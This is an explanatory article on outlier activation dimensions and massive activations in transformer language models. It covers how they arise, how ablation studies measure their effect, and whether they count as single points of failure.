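# Outlier activation dimensions as single points of failure in language models

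## What happens inside a transformer, and what a single point of failure is

Outlier activation dimensions are coordinates in a language model's internal state whose values are far larger than the rest, often by a factor of a thousand or more. They occur in most models that use the transformer, the neural-network design behind nearly all current language models, and removing a handful of these values can ruin a model. Sun, Chen and colleagues (*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, 2024) set four of them, out of millions of values, to zero in LLaMA2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model that Meta released in 2023. The model's average score on five question-answering tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, which is no better than guessing, and it could no longer usefully predict ordinary text. Zeroing four ordinary-sized values did no harm.

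In engineering, a single point of failure is a small part whose loss stops a whole machine. Deciding whether outlier dimensions qualify is harder than this one experiment suggests, and requires some knowledge of how a transformer works.

### From a token to a prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and an embedding table turns each token into a list of numbers called its hidden state. LLaMA2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, 4,096 numbers per token and 32 layers, according to *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025). Each position in the hidden state is a dimension (papers also say channel or feature), and the number in one dimension, for one token at one layer, is an activation. Dimension 700 is the same position at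 layer 3 and layer 20.

Each layer consists of an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, which makes 64 blocks in LLaMA2-7B. No block replaces the hidden state. Each computes an update and adds it on. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, write the step as

$$h_{i+1} = h_i + F_i(\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h_i))$$

where $h_i$ is the hidden state that enters block $i$ and $F_i$ is whatever that block computes. Because every step is an addition, the hidden state at any depth equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all blocks so far. This running sum is the residual stream. A number that one block writes into a dimension stays there until later blocks write something that cancels it.

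RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalization, rescales a vector to a fixed length:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\lVert h \rVert$ is the Euclidean length of the vector. With 4,096 dimensions, every normalized state has length 64. (Real models also multiply each dimension by a learned constant, which one can fold into the next matrix.) *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed this normalization as a form of LayerNorm that needs less computation. LayerNorm, the older method used in GPT-2, also subtracts the mean of the vector. The new method gave comparable results with 7% to 64% less running time. The Llama, Mistral and Qwen families now use it (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, 2026).

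The formula keeps only the direction of a vector, so making a state ten times as long doesn't change the result. It also means that one huge value shrinks all the others. For example, the four-dimensional state (1, −1, 1, −1) already has length √4 = 2, so RMSNorm doesn't change it. If the first entry becomes 1,000, the result is roughly (2, −0.002, 0.002, −0.002), and the other three entries are close to zero. Normalization changes only the copy of the state that enters a block. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) places it before every attention block, every feed-forward block and the final output in LLaMA2. The residual stream keeps its raw values between those points, so a dimension can hold a value in the thousands even though the model normalizes 65 times before it produces an answer.

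Attention is the only place where tokens exchange information. An attention block contains many heads working in parallel, and each head multiplies every normalized hidden state by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, the head compares that token's query with the key of each token $j$ up to and including $i$, and a function called softmax turns the comparisons into weights:

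$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}{\sum_{m \le i}\exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}})}$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of components in a query or key. The head's output for token $i$ is the average of the values, weighted by $a_{ij}$, and a further matrix combines the outputs of all heads. The weights are positive and sum to one, so even when no token in view holds anything useful, the head still distributes its full weight among them. The first token of a text has only itself in view, so its weight on itself is always one.

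The feed-forward block works on each token separately. In the Llama design it has three matrices, named gate, up and down:

$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\,\big(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\,x)\big)$$

The gate and up matrices each turn the normalized state $x$ into a longer list, about 2.7 times as long in the original *LLaMA* (2023) design. The function SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and reduces large negative ones to nearly zero. The symbol ⊙ means that the two lists are multiplied entry by entry, and the down matrix brings the product back to 4,096 numbers. Because the block multiplies two quantities that both depend on the same input, it can produce very large outputs more easily than a single matrix could.

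After the last block, the model normalizes the hidden state once more, and a final matrix turns it into 32,000 scores, one per token in the vocabulary. Another softmax converts these scores into probabilities. Training adjusts all the matrices so that the actual next token gets a high probability. This objective does not reward the model for distributing its computation evenly across its dimensions.

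### How researchers measure damage

An ablation is an experiment that removes or overwrites a component and measures what changes. The usual yardstick is perplexity, which for a text of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_{<t})\Big)$$

with $P(x_t \mid x_{<t})$ the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. Intact, LLaMA2-7B scores 5.47 on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, so on average it is about as unsure as someone choosing among five or six equally likely tokens. A model that spread its probability evenly over the whole vocabulary would score 32,000. Perplexities in the millions, which turn up often in ablation papers, are therefore worse than ignorance: the damaged model puts its confidence in wrong tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues even report an infinite perplexity for the zeroed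 model, which on a computer can come from a probability too small, or a total too large, for the number format in use.

Perplexity can rise without limit, so it is a poor way to compare two ruined models. Zero-shot accuracy, the share of test questions a model gets right with no worked examples in the prompt, falls only to roughly the level of blind guessing. In the opening case, three of the five tests (BoolQ, PIQA and WinoGrande) offer two options per question, and the other two (ARC-Easy and ARC-Challenge) mostly offer four. Blind guessing would average about 40% across the five, so a model that scores 36.75% has no measurable ability left on these tests.

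Ablating a component means replacing its value with another. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average over many texts, and resample ablation uses its value on some other text. These replacements can have very different effects. For example, setting the four values in LLaMA2-7B to their averages does no visible harm, unlike setting them to zero. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all three methods on one scale. They compare a true statement with a matching false one and measure how much of the difference between the two survives in a component. A score of +1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal, and −1 is the signal of the opposite statement. The scores for zero and mean ablation depend on the data and vary by prompt. A report of an ablation's effect is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the replacement.

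McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that when they ablated one attention layer, another compensated for part of the loss, even in models trained without dropout, the random deletions that might have taught them to compensate. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same for single attention heads across ordinary text, but called the process imperfect and noisy. Ahmad and colleagues doubt that anything gets repaired. They looked at 81 downstream directions in four models, from the Gemma, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families, and found that the contribution of 68 of them changed linearly with the size of the intervention. Most of the 68 already counteract the signal in the intact model, so removing the signal takes away what they were counteracting and doesn't switch on a backup.

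On either account, ablation tends to understate how much a component matters. This bias is harmless in experiments that end in collapse, since any compensation by the model was plainly not enough. Overstating a component's importance is the more serious worry. If a dimension of the first token normally holds −1,500, setting it to zero gives the later layers an input unlike any they received in training, and part of the damage may come from that unfamiliar value.

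### What makes a part a single point of failure

NASA's *Safety and Mission Assurance Acronyms, Abbreviations, and Definitions* (2018) defines a single failure point as an independent element "the failure of which would result in loss of objectives, hardware, or crew". Fault tree analysis, a method that works backward from a breakdown to its possible causes, makes the idea more exact. A minimal cut set is a smallest combination of component failures that is enough to bring the system down, and IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* equates a minimal cut set of size one with a single point of failure. For a component of a language model, this comes to four conditions:

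1. The component is small: a few numbers, say, out of billions.
2. Its failure alone makes the model collapse.
3. Nothing else in the system substitutes for it.
4. An accident or an attacker can reach it.

NASA's definition does not require a single point of failure to be small, but the term is only interesting when the component is small. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers one at a time from GPT-2 and Pythia models and found that losing the first was catastrophic. They suspect that the first layer is an extension of the embedding. That layer is indispensable, but a layer in a model like LLaMA2-7B holds about 200 million weights, roughly a thirtieth of the total, so it is not very surprising that removing that much of a model would break it.

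The word "alone" in the second condition excludes components that cause collapse only when they fail together. In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) identified four neurons (single numbers computed inside a layer) in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and zeroed them in every possible combination. The intact model had a perplexity of 17.9. Perplexity stayed below 18.5 with any one neuron zeroed and was between 22 and 25 with any three zeroed, but it rose to about 1.6 million with all four zeroed. The four neurons are therefore a minimal cut set of size four. Each is dispensable as long as the others work, so none is a single point of failure. In the opening case, the experimenters also zeroed four values together, so the collapse does not show that zeroing any one of them would have been enough.

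A set of redundant parts can still be as fragile as a single part if one cause can disable all of them. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) gives the example of identical valves with the same manufacturing defect, which can all fail at once and leave no backup. It therefore matters a great deal whether several outliers have a common source.

"Collapse" needs a threshold too. Qin and colleagues define it as a tenfold rise in perplexity, which is fairly lenient. By that rule Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct collapses when its perplexity goes from 7.4 to 101, which is still far below 1.6 million. A stricter test is whether accuracy falls to the level of guessing, and removing most large components of a model does not cause that. Basu, Basu and Deb (2026), in *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, found that 21 of the 32 layers of LLaMA2-7B can each be removed with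 less than half a point of added perplexity, although setting four values to zero destroys the same model. Removing several layers does more damage, but the decline is gradual. *No Free Swap* (2026) reports that removing one, two and three layers from GPT-2-Medium raised perplexity by about 5%, 12% and 22%. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026) found that removing seven layers from LLaMA3.1 8B lowered average accuracy on six tests from 75.9% to between 58% and 62%, depending on how the layers were chosen, while guessing would have scored about 38%.

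The third condition adds the manner of failure, because a substitute may cover only some of the ways a part can fail. NASA describes two amplifiers wired in parallel. If one fails open, so that no current passes, the other keeps working, but if either fails short, the whole system fails. A dimension of a hidden state can likewise go to zero, stick at its average or jump to an extreme value, and a model that survives one of these failures may not survive another. The manner of failure also matters for weights. When Basu and colleagues crudely compressed one early feed-forward matrix in GPT-2 Small, out of 468 matrices, perplexity rose from 23 to about 460,000. They caution that their simple method inflates such figures compared with methods that take the activations into account.

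Ablation experiments don't test whether an accident or an attacker could reach the activations they change. Sun, Chen and colleagues could overwrite four activations because they controlled the program that ran the model. Activations exist only while the model processes a text, and it computes them afresh for the next one. Without control of the program, an accident or an attacker can change them only through the input or the stored weights, where a stray ionizing particle can turn a 0 into a 1.

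## Outlier dimensions, outlier features and massive activations

The four values that Sun, Chen and colleagues set to zero in LLaMA2-7B are massive activations, one of several kinds of outlier in transformers. Papers call most of the other kinds "outlier dimensions" or "outlier features", even though some are stored weights and others are computed values, and some appear at nearly every token and others at only one or two. A finding about one kind may therefore not hold for another.

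### Large columns and large cells

The hidden states of a text at one layer form a grid with a row for each token and a column for each dimension. Here is a small piece of such a grid, with invented values of realistic size:

| Token | Dimension A | Dimension B | Dimension C | Dimension D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 0.3 | −9 | **−1,270** | 0.2 |
| is | −0.6 | −11 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| warm | 0.2 | −8 | −0.2 | 0.9 |
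| . | 0.1 | −10 | 0.7 | −0.3 |
| Winter | −0.4 | −12 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

Dimension B is an outlier feature because its values are moderately large at every token. Dimension C is ordinary except at the first token, where it has a massive activation.

The usual definition of an outlier feature comes from *LLM.int8()* (Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues, 2022), a paper on running large models with 8-bit numbers. A dimension qualifies if it reaches a magnitude of 6.0 in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% or more of the tokens. Dettmers and colleagues looked for such values in the inputs to the attention matrices and the first feed-forward matrix. In a model like GPT-2, most of those inputs are normalized copies of the residual stream rather than its raw values.

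Dettmers and colleagues chose these thresholds for practical reasons. 8-bit arithmetic no longer raised perplexity when they kept 16-bit precision for every dimension that reached 6.0. They set the required shares of layers and tokens so that the rule would select a single dimension in their smallest model.

By this rule, the smallest GPT-2 (117 million parameters) has one outlier feature, a model with 6.7 billion parameters has six, and a model with 13 billion has seven. In the 6.7-billion model, the six dimensions are large in every layer and at about 75% of tokens, producing roughly 150,000 outlier values in a text of 2,048 tokens. The most common outlier in the 13-billion model has a median value of −58, while values in ordinary dimensions are mostly between −3.5 and 3.5.

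The spread across layers looks sudden when plotted against model size, but it is smooth when plotted against perplexity. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, the outliers affect only 62% of layers and 28% of tokens. However, GPT-J comes from a different developer than the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

A massive activation is a single value. Sun, Chen and colleagues require a magnitude above 100 that is also at least, or around, 1,000 times the median, where the median covers all tokens and dimensions at that layer. They call this definition loose. Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, write it as a strict test of whether a model has any massive activations:

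$$\max(|h|) > 100 \quad\text{and}\quad \max(|h|) \ge 1000 \cdot \mathrm{median}(|h|)$$

In LLaMA2-7B, the four largest activations are 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, against a median of 0.2, so the largest is about 13,000 times the median. They occur in only two dimensions, 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. A text without a full stop or newline has only two such activations, both at the first token.

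Sun, Chen and colleagues found that none of the dimensions with massive activations in two LLaMA2 models were outlier features. To identify outlier features, they applied the 2022 rule and also required a dimension to pass in more than 90 of 100 texts. They found 10 in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B.

This result follows partly from the criterion. The texts were 4,096 tokens long, and a dimension had to be large at about 246 of those tokens to qualify, whereas massive activations in these models occur at only one or two. But the result also shows that dimension 1415, besides being enormous at two tokens, was not moderately large at hundreds of others. The counts of 10 and 25 are not directly comparable with the earlier six and seven, because Sun, Chen and colleagues generally measured the residual stream itself.

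### Where massive activations occur

The number and position of massive activations differ between models, even within one family:

| Model | Five largest magnitudes | Median | Dimensions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 2,622; 1,547; 802; 477; 157 | 0.2 | 1415, 2533 | First token; first full stop or newline |
| LLaMA2-13B | 1,264; 781; 51; 50.5; 47 | 0.4 | 2100, 4743 | First token only |
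| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100; 5,296; 1,015; 468; 303 | 0.3 | 2070, 3398 | First token; punctuation and newlines; some words such as "and" and "of" |

The line between massive and merely large activations is sharp in some models and arbitrary in others. It is clearest in LLaMA2-13B, which has two massive activations, with the next value 15 times smaller. Values fall off gradually in Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, where each feed-forward block contains several separate networks (experts) and only a few process any given token. Mixtral's tenth-largest value is still 183. Its median is 0.3, so the strict threshold of 1,000 times the median is about 300, which its fifth-largest value barely passes. LLaMA2-7B's fifth-largest value falls a little short, at roughly 785 times the median.

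The values of massive activations hardly change from text to text. Over 100 texts, the two largest in LLaMA2-7B averaged 2,557 and −1,507, with standard deviations of 141 and 83, between 5% and 6% of the average size. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviations were about 1%. By contrast, at five of the six ordinary positions that Sun, Chen and colleagues tracked, the standard deviation was larger than the average value.

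Sun, Canziani and colleagues add that the affected dimensions spike together, with almost fixed ratios between them. The four values in LLaMA2-7B fit this description if each pair belongs to one token, because 2,622 is 1.69 times 1,547 and 802 is 1.68 times 477. The four values therefore behave more like one pattern that appears at two tokens in different strengths than like four independent parts.

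In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations first appear in the output of layer 2 and stay nearly constant until layer 30 of 32. In LLaMA2-13B, they first appear at layer 4 of 40. Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced them to individual blocks. In LLaMA2-7B, block 4 of 64 (the feed-forward half of layer 2) writes the values and block 62 cancels them. In Qwen3-8B, block 14 of 72 writes them and blocks 70 and 72 cancel them. In both models, the values are present for most of the depth but are removed before the prediction.

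Massive activations occur at different tokens in different models. In LLaMA2-13B, GPT-2 and MPT, they appear only at the first token. LLaMA2-70B, Mistral-7B, Falcon-40B and Phi-2 also have them at punctuation marks and at words with little meaning of their own. In LLaMA2-70B, the token "2" can have one, but only in some contexts, such as dates.

The position of massive activations can also depend on the prompt format. Many models expect every text to start with a special beginning-of-sequence token. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024), in *House of Cards*, fed Mistral-7B a short text without that token and found the massive activations at the first full stop, not at the first word. When they put the token at the front, the massive activations moved there from the full stop. When they inserted it after the full stop, both tokens had massive activations. In the two smaller LLaMA2 models, adding the token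 doesn't change the positions. A measurement in one prompt format may therefore miss massive activations that another format would reveal.

Sun, Chen and colleagues found that instruction tuning, the further training that turns a raw model into a chat assistant, left the values and positions of massive activations almost unchanged in the LLaMA2 and Mistral models they compared. In Mixtral, however, the massive activations at newline tokens disappeared.

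### Outlier weights and last-layer outliers

Before anyone described massive activations, researchers had found outliers among the stored weights of BERT, a 2018 model from Google that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. BERT normalizes after each block and not before it, so the hidden state that one layer passes to the next is itself the output of a LayerNorm:

$$y = \gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta$$

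Here $\hat{x}$ is the normalized vector, and the learned vectors $\gamma$ and $\beta$ hold each dimension's scale and bias, respectively. If a dimension's scale and bias are both unusually large, its value tends to be large whatever the text.

In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) defined an outlier dimension as one whose scale and bias weights both lie at least three standard deviations from their averages across dimensions, in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, this rule selects 2 of the 768 dimensions, numbers 308 and 381. They found two or three outlier dimensions in each of six BERT-type models, but had to relax the rule for two models. They required only a third of the layers for BERT-large, and only two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a variant from Facebook.

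The position of these outliers seems to depend on chance during training. Kovaleva and colleagues found that two published versions of BERT-base with the same architecture had outliers in different dimensions and with different signs. In a brief test, up to 95% of tokens had abnormally large values in the outlier dimensions. BERT's outliers therefore look more like the full column in the grid above than the single cell.

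Outlier weights can also accompany massive activations. Earlier work found an extreme normalization weight in dimension 2100 of LLaMA2-13B, and Sun, Chen and colleagues note that this dimension is one of the model's two massive-activation dimensions.

Another group of outliers appears in the last layer. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, gave eight models 50,000 passages of 100 words each and recorded the last-layer activations used to predict the next token. They pooled all the magnitudes and treated the top 1% as extreme. A dimension counts as an outlier if its median magnitude over the passages falls in that top 1%, so it must be extreme for at least half of the inputs. At most 2% of a model's dimensions can therefore qualify.

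The number of last-layer outlier dimensions ranged from 4 in OPT-13B to 38 in Qwen-14B, with 12 in Llama3-8B and 28 in Mistral-7B. In every model, their magnitudes were on average at least eight standard deviations above the mean. Most of these dimensions were not outliers in earlier layers, so they are not just outlier features that persist to the end. They also differ from massive activations because they are large for most inputs, less extreme and more numerous. Macocco and colleagues found no massive activations in the last layer, which fits with late blocks cancelling them. In most of the models, the last-layer outliers help to predict common words.

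### Cases that strain the definitions

*What We Keep of What We Forget* (Ali, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) found that residual stream activations in OLMoE, a small mixture-of-experts model, are about 100 times smaller than those in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where the largest is 1,432. An equally prominent value in OLMoE would be about 14, and a test with a fixed cutoff would miss it, however much it stood out from its neighbours.

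The cutoff of 100 is flawed because RMSNorm discards the overall size of a state. If someone divided LLaMA2-7B's embeddings and the output of every block by 100, the model would assign the same probabilities as before (apart from rounding and the tiny constant RMSNorm adds to avoid dividing by zero). But its largest value would be 26, so by definition it would have no massive activations. The ratio to the median would not change, which makes it the more meaningful half of the definition.

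The ratio can also flag components that have little effect on performance. Ali and colleagues used a version of the test that ignores absolute scale, and it flagged one expert in OLMoE, but the model performed about equally well without that expert. An ablation is therefore needed to confirm that a candidate found by size is a single point of failure.

Whether a dimension that is large in only one layer counts as an outlier depends on the definition. It is not an outlier feature, because that rule requires large values in at least a quarter of the layers. In the smallest model that Dettmers and colleagues studied, the second most common outlier appeared in only one layer, and they took this as a sign that their threshold was reasonable. The BERT rule would also exclude such a dimension. The definition of a massive activation has no condition about layers, so one sufficiently large value is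 enough. If the layer is the last one, the dimension can be a last-layer outlier.

Such brief outliers should be uncommon in the middle layers, because a value in the residual stream persists until a later block cancels it, but they are easier to produce at the end. In Gemma-7B, Owen and colleagues observed that the largest activation magnitude peaks sharply in the last layer instead of following the usual long plateau.

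Text length can also change the classification. In a 33-token sentence, two tokens make up 6% of the total, so LLaMA2-7B's dimension 1415 would meet the 2022 rule for outlier features through its two massive activations alone, if the rule were applied to the residual stream. The distinction between outlier features and massive activations is therefore reliable only for long texts.

### Which models researchers have measured

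Sun, Chen and colleagues examined 25 models from eight families, the newest of which was Llama 3. Owen and colleagues tested 18 models, including Llama 3.2, Phi-4, Mistral-7B v0.3, and the first three generations of Gemma. When the input included the beginning-of-sequence token, 17 of the 18 had massive activations. In the Gemma 3 models, some values were too large for the common 16-bit format float16, whose maximum is about 65,500.

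The exception was the 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, from the Allen Institute for AI, which has no massive activations, although its predecessor OLMo-7B does. Macocco and colleagues counted 24 last-layer outliers in the 13-billion version of OLMo 2. If the two sizes are alike, a model can have last-layer outliers without massive activations.

Massive activations also occur in larger models. Oh and colleagues located their source in layer 2 of 32 in Llama-3-8B, layer 4 of 80 in Llama-3-70B and layer 6 of 126 in Llama-3.1-405B. Sun, Canziani and colleagues measured Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and found the same rise, plateau and fall as in LLaMA2.

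Mixture-of-experts models vary more in how their activations grow. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports massive activations in models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral series. In one of these models, three experts in layers 1, 2 and 3 build up the massive activation in stages, whereas a single layer produces it in LLaMA2-7B. Ali and colleagues found that activations in the 16-billion-parameter model Moonlight grow smoothly with depth.

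All of these models have publicly available weights. Researchers have to run a model on their own machines to measure its hidden states, so outside researchers cannot check whether the closed models most people use have the same outliers.

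## How one layer produces a massive activation

Massive activations begin at what Sun, Canziani and colleagues call a step-up block and end at one or more step-down blocks. Before the step-up block, the first token's values are about as large as any other token's. The blocks in between barely change the massive activations, because the values they add in the same dimensions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. The step-down blocks then cancel the massive activations by adding values of matching size and opposite sign.

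Sun, Canziani and colleagues located these blocks in seven models, six of which are listed below. Even-numbered blocks are feed-forward blocks and odd-numbered blocks are attention blocks.

| Model | Blocks | Step-up | Step-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| LLaMA2-13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
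| Qwen3-14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Only early feed-forward blocks write the massive activations. Attention blocks take part in cancelling them in four of the six models, and in Qwen3-14B an attention block does this alone. The mechanism described below applies to feed-forward blocks, so it can't explain the cancellation in Qwen3-14B.

### Why a single block is enough

The feed-forward formula is easier to analyse one output dimension at a time, as a sum over the block's intermediate numbers, or neurons. Let $h$ be the normalized state of one token, $g_j$ and $u_j$ the $j$-th rows of the gate and up matrices, and $D_{kj}$ the entry of the down matrix that carries neuron $j$ into dimension $k$. The block's output in dimension $k$ is

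$$F(h)_k = \sum_j D_{kj}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(g_j \cdot h)\,(u_j \cdot h)$$

SiLU acts roughly as a gate, open at 5 (which becomes 4.97) and closed at −5 (which becomes −0.03). Sun, Canziani and colleagues ran 1,024 sentences through LLaMA2-7B and compared the list of numbers that enters SiLU with the list that leaves it. At tokens with massive activations, the two lists had nearly the same direction and length. For these tokens one can therefore replace $\mathrm{SiLU}(z)$ with $z$, which gives

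$$F(h)_k \approx \sum_j D_{kj}\,(g_j \cdot h)(u_j \cdot h) = h^\top U_k h, \qquad U_k = \sum_j D_{kj}\, g_j u_j^\top$$

This is a quadratic form, in which every term multiplies two entries of $h$. Swapping the rows and columns of $U_k$ doesn't change the result, so one can use the symmetric matrix $S_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(U_k + U_k^\top)$ instead. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_m$ of length one, each with an eigenvalue $\lambda_m$, and they split the output into separate terms:

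$$h^\top S_k h = \sum_m \lambda_m (s_m \cdot h)^2$$

Each term measures how far $h$ points along one direction, squares the result and multiplies it by a fixed number. In ordinary dimensions, no eigenvalue stands out. In the dimensions with massive activations, one eigenvalue $\lambda$ is orders of magnitude larger than the others, so only its term matters. Call its eigenvector $s$ and the angle between $s$ and the token's state $\theta$. RMSNorm gives $h$ a length of $\sqrt{d}$, so $s \cdot h = \sqrt{d}\cos\theta$ and

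$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2 = \lambda\, d \cos^2\theta$$

(The last line of the published derivation reads $\lambda\sqrt{d}\cos\theta$, which omits the square.) The direction $s$ is the trigger direction.

Suppose that $d$ is 4,096 and $\lambda$ is 0.8. A token whose state has a cosine of 0.9 with the trigger direction gets an output of about 2,650, while a token with a cosine of 0.02 gets about 1.3. The second token is typical, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions usually has a cosine of about 1/64, or 0.016, with any given direction. The first token's cosine is 45 times as large, and because the output scales with the square of the cosine, its output is about 2,000 times as large.

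In the real block, the sign of the cosine between the state and the trigger direction matters, although the formula gives the same output for −0.9 as for 0.9. When the state points the opposite way, the large gate inputs become negative and SiLU reduces them to almost zero, so the approximation behind the formula fails.

The large eigenvalues can be traced to the weights. The down matrix has abnormally large entries for the affected dimensions, and the most extreme of these are the super weights that some models cannot work without. The neurons that feed these entries have nearly parallel gate and up rows, so each one multiplies two roughly proportional numbers, which amounts to squaring. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun, Canziani and colleagues found unusually large matrices $U_k$ only in the step-up and step-down blocks. Oh and colleagues had already traced the enormous values in Llama-3-8B to the neurons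 of layer 2, one step before the down matrix.

The affected dimensions in LLaMA2-7B also share almost the same trigger direction, which explains why they become large together. Their outputs all contain the same factor $d\cos^2\theta$, so the ratio between any two outputs equals the ratio of their eigenvalues, whatever the token. The two largest values in the model average 2,557 and −1,507. If the first has an eigenvalue of 0.8, the second needs one of about −0.47. The same eigenvalues, with a cosine of about 0.5, fit the smaller pair of values at the first full stop, which have magnitudes of 802 and 477. A single neuron could produce this pattern because it writes to all dimensions through one column of the down matrix, whose entries have fixed ratios.

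The dimensions that carry massive activations seem to depend on chance during training. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) compared three versions of Pythia-410m that differ only in their random seed. The three dimensions with the largest activations in one version did not overlap with those in another.

### Why the first token points in the trigger direction

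Sun, Canziani and colleagues placed every token in a model's vocabulary in first position, one at a time, and checked for massive activations. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of 32,000 tokens produced them, and in Qwen3-8B 151,830 of 151,936 did. The lowest rate among the seven models was 98.4%. Most of the tokens that didn't produce them were rare characters from scripts with little training data, whose embeddings had barely changed from their initial values. Tokens that produced massive activations in first position rarely did so later in a text.

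The identity of the token therefore matters very little. What the first token has in every text is an attention weight of one on itself. Each head then passes on that token's own value vector without mixing in anything else, and the whole attention block reduces to multiplication by a fixed matrix:

$$F_{\text{attn}}(h_1) = M h_1, \qquad M = \sum_{a} W_O^{(a)} W_V^{(a)}$$

Here $h_1$ is the first token's normalized state, and $W_V^{(a)}$ and $W_O^{(a)}$ are the value and output matrices of head $a$. The matrix $M$ is the same for every prompt, and in the trained models it turns the first token's state toward the trigger direction. A later token's attention output is a mixture that depends on the preceding text.

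Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found that LLaMA2 produces massive activations in two stages. After the first attention layer, a flat boundary separates the states of first tokens from those of all others, and one neuron in the next feed-forward block distinguishes the two groups perfectly. A few neurons one layer later then add the enormous values. When they set those neurons to zero, the first token's state vector became much shorter.

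The mark that the first attention layer leaves may be partly a matter of size. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, model each value vector as a part common to all tokens plus an individual part in a random direction. If the value vectors have length one and a cosine of $\alpha$ with the common direction, and a token distributes its attention with weights $p_i$, the expected squared length of its attention output is

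$$\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

For the first token the sum is one, so its output keeps its full length. A token that spreads its attention evenly over 64 tokens has a sum of 1/64, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ the length drops to about 0.51. In the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B, Peng and colleagues measured a drop from 0.87 at the first token to 0.59 at the 65th. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) similarly reports that variance falls sharply after the first position.

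Peng and colleagues' model explains why the first token's output is longer than the others, but not why its direction is steadier. They argue that the direction is steadier because nothing is mixed into the first token's output. But averaging cancels what differs between tokens and leaves what they share, so it should bring later tokens closer to a shared direction. The steady direction must come from the learned matrices instead.

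An experiment by Li and colleagues (2026), which Peng and colleagues describe, supports the idea that isolation matters. When Li and colleagues stopped a token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it, it became an attention sink, a token that receives much of the other tokens' attention. Raising the variance of the token's attention output had the same effect, but just increasing the norm of its hidden state did not.

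Full stops and newlines can be isolated in a similar way. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the embeddings of these tokens point in nearly the same direction as the scale weights that RMSNorm learns, so normalization leaves the tokens with unusually large values in the early attention blocks. Many heads then put most of a delimiter's attention on the delimiter itself, whatever comes before it, so the fixed matrix $M$ approximately applies. This doesn't by itself explain why only the first full stop or newline in a text has massive activations in LLaMA2-7B.

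Mistral-7B is an exception to the rule about first tokens. When the text lacks a beginning-of-sequence token, its massive activations move to the first full stop. Peng and colleagues measured how often attention heads put more than 30% of their weight on the first token. Removing the special token reduced this rate from 87% to 2% in Mistral-7B, but only from 94% to 89% in Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute the difference to sliding-window attention, which lets each token attend only to a stretch of recent text. Later tokens soon can't attend to the first one, so such a model has less use for a mechanism that recognizes first position, and Mistral-7B relies on the embedding of the special token instead.

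### Does a single layer explain everything?

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. They called the layer where massive activations first appear the "massive emergence layer" and found one in each of ten models. In Qwen3-4B, it was layer 7 for every input they tried, from about 10 tokens to more than 1,000.

Shi and colleagues' main addition is that the normalization just before the feed-forward block amplifies the massive activation. In layer 7, the first token's values lie in dimensions where RMSNorm has large learned scale weights, so this token enters the feed-forward block much larger than the others. When they removed this normalization, the massive activation still appeared but was much smaller. This fits the quadratic account, in which the scale weights are already folded into the gate and up matrices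 and so contribute to $\lambda$.

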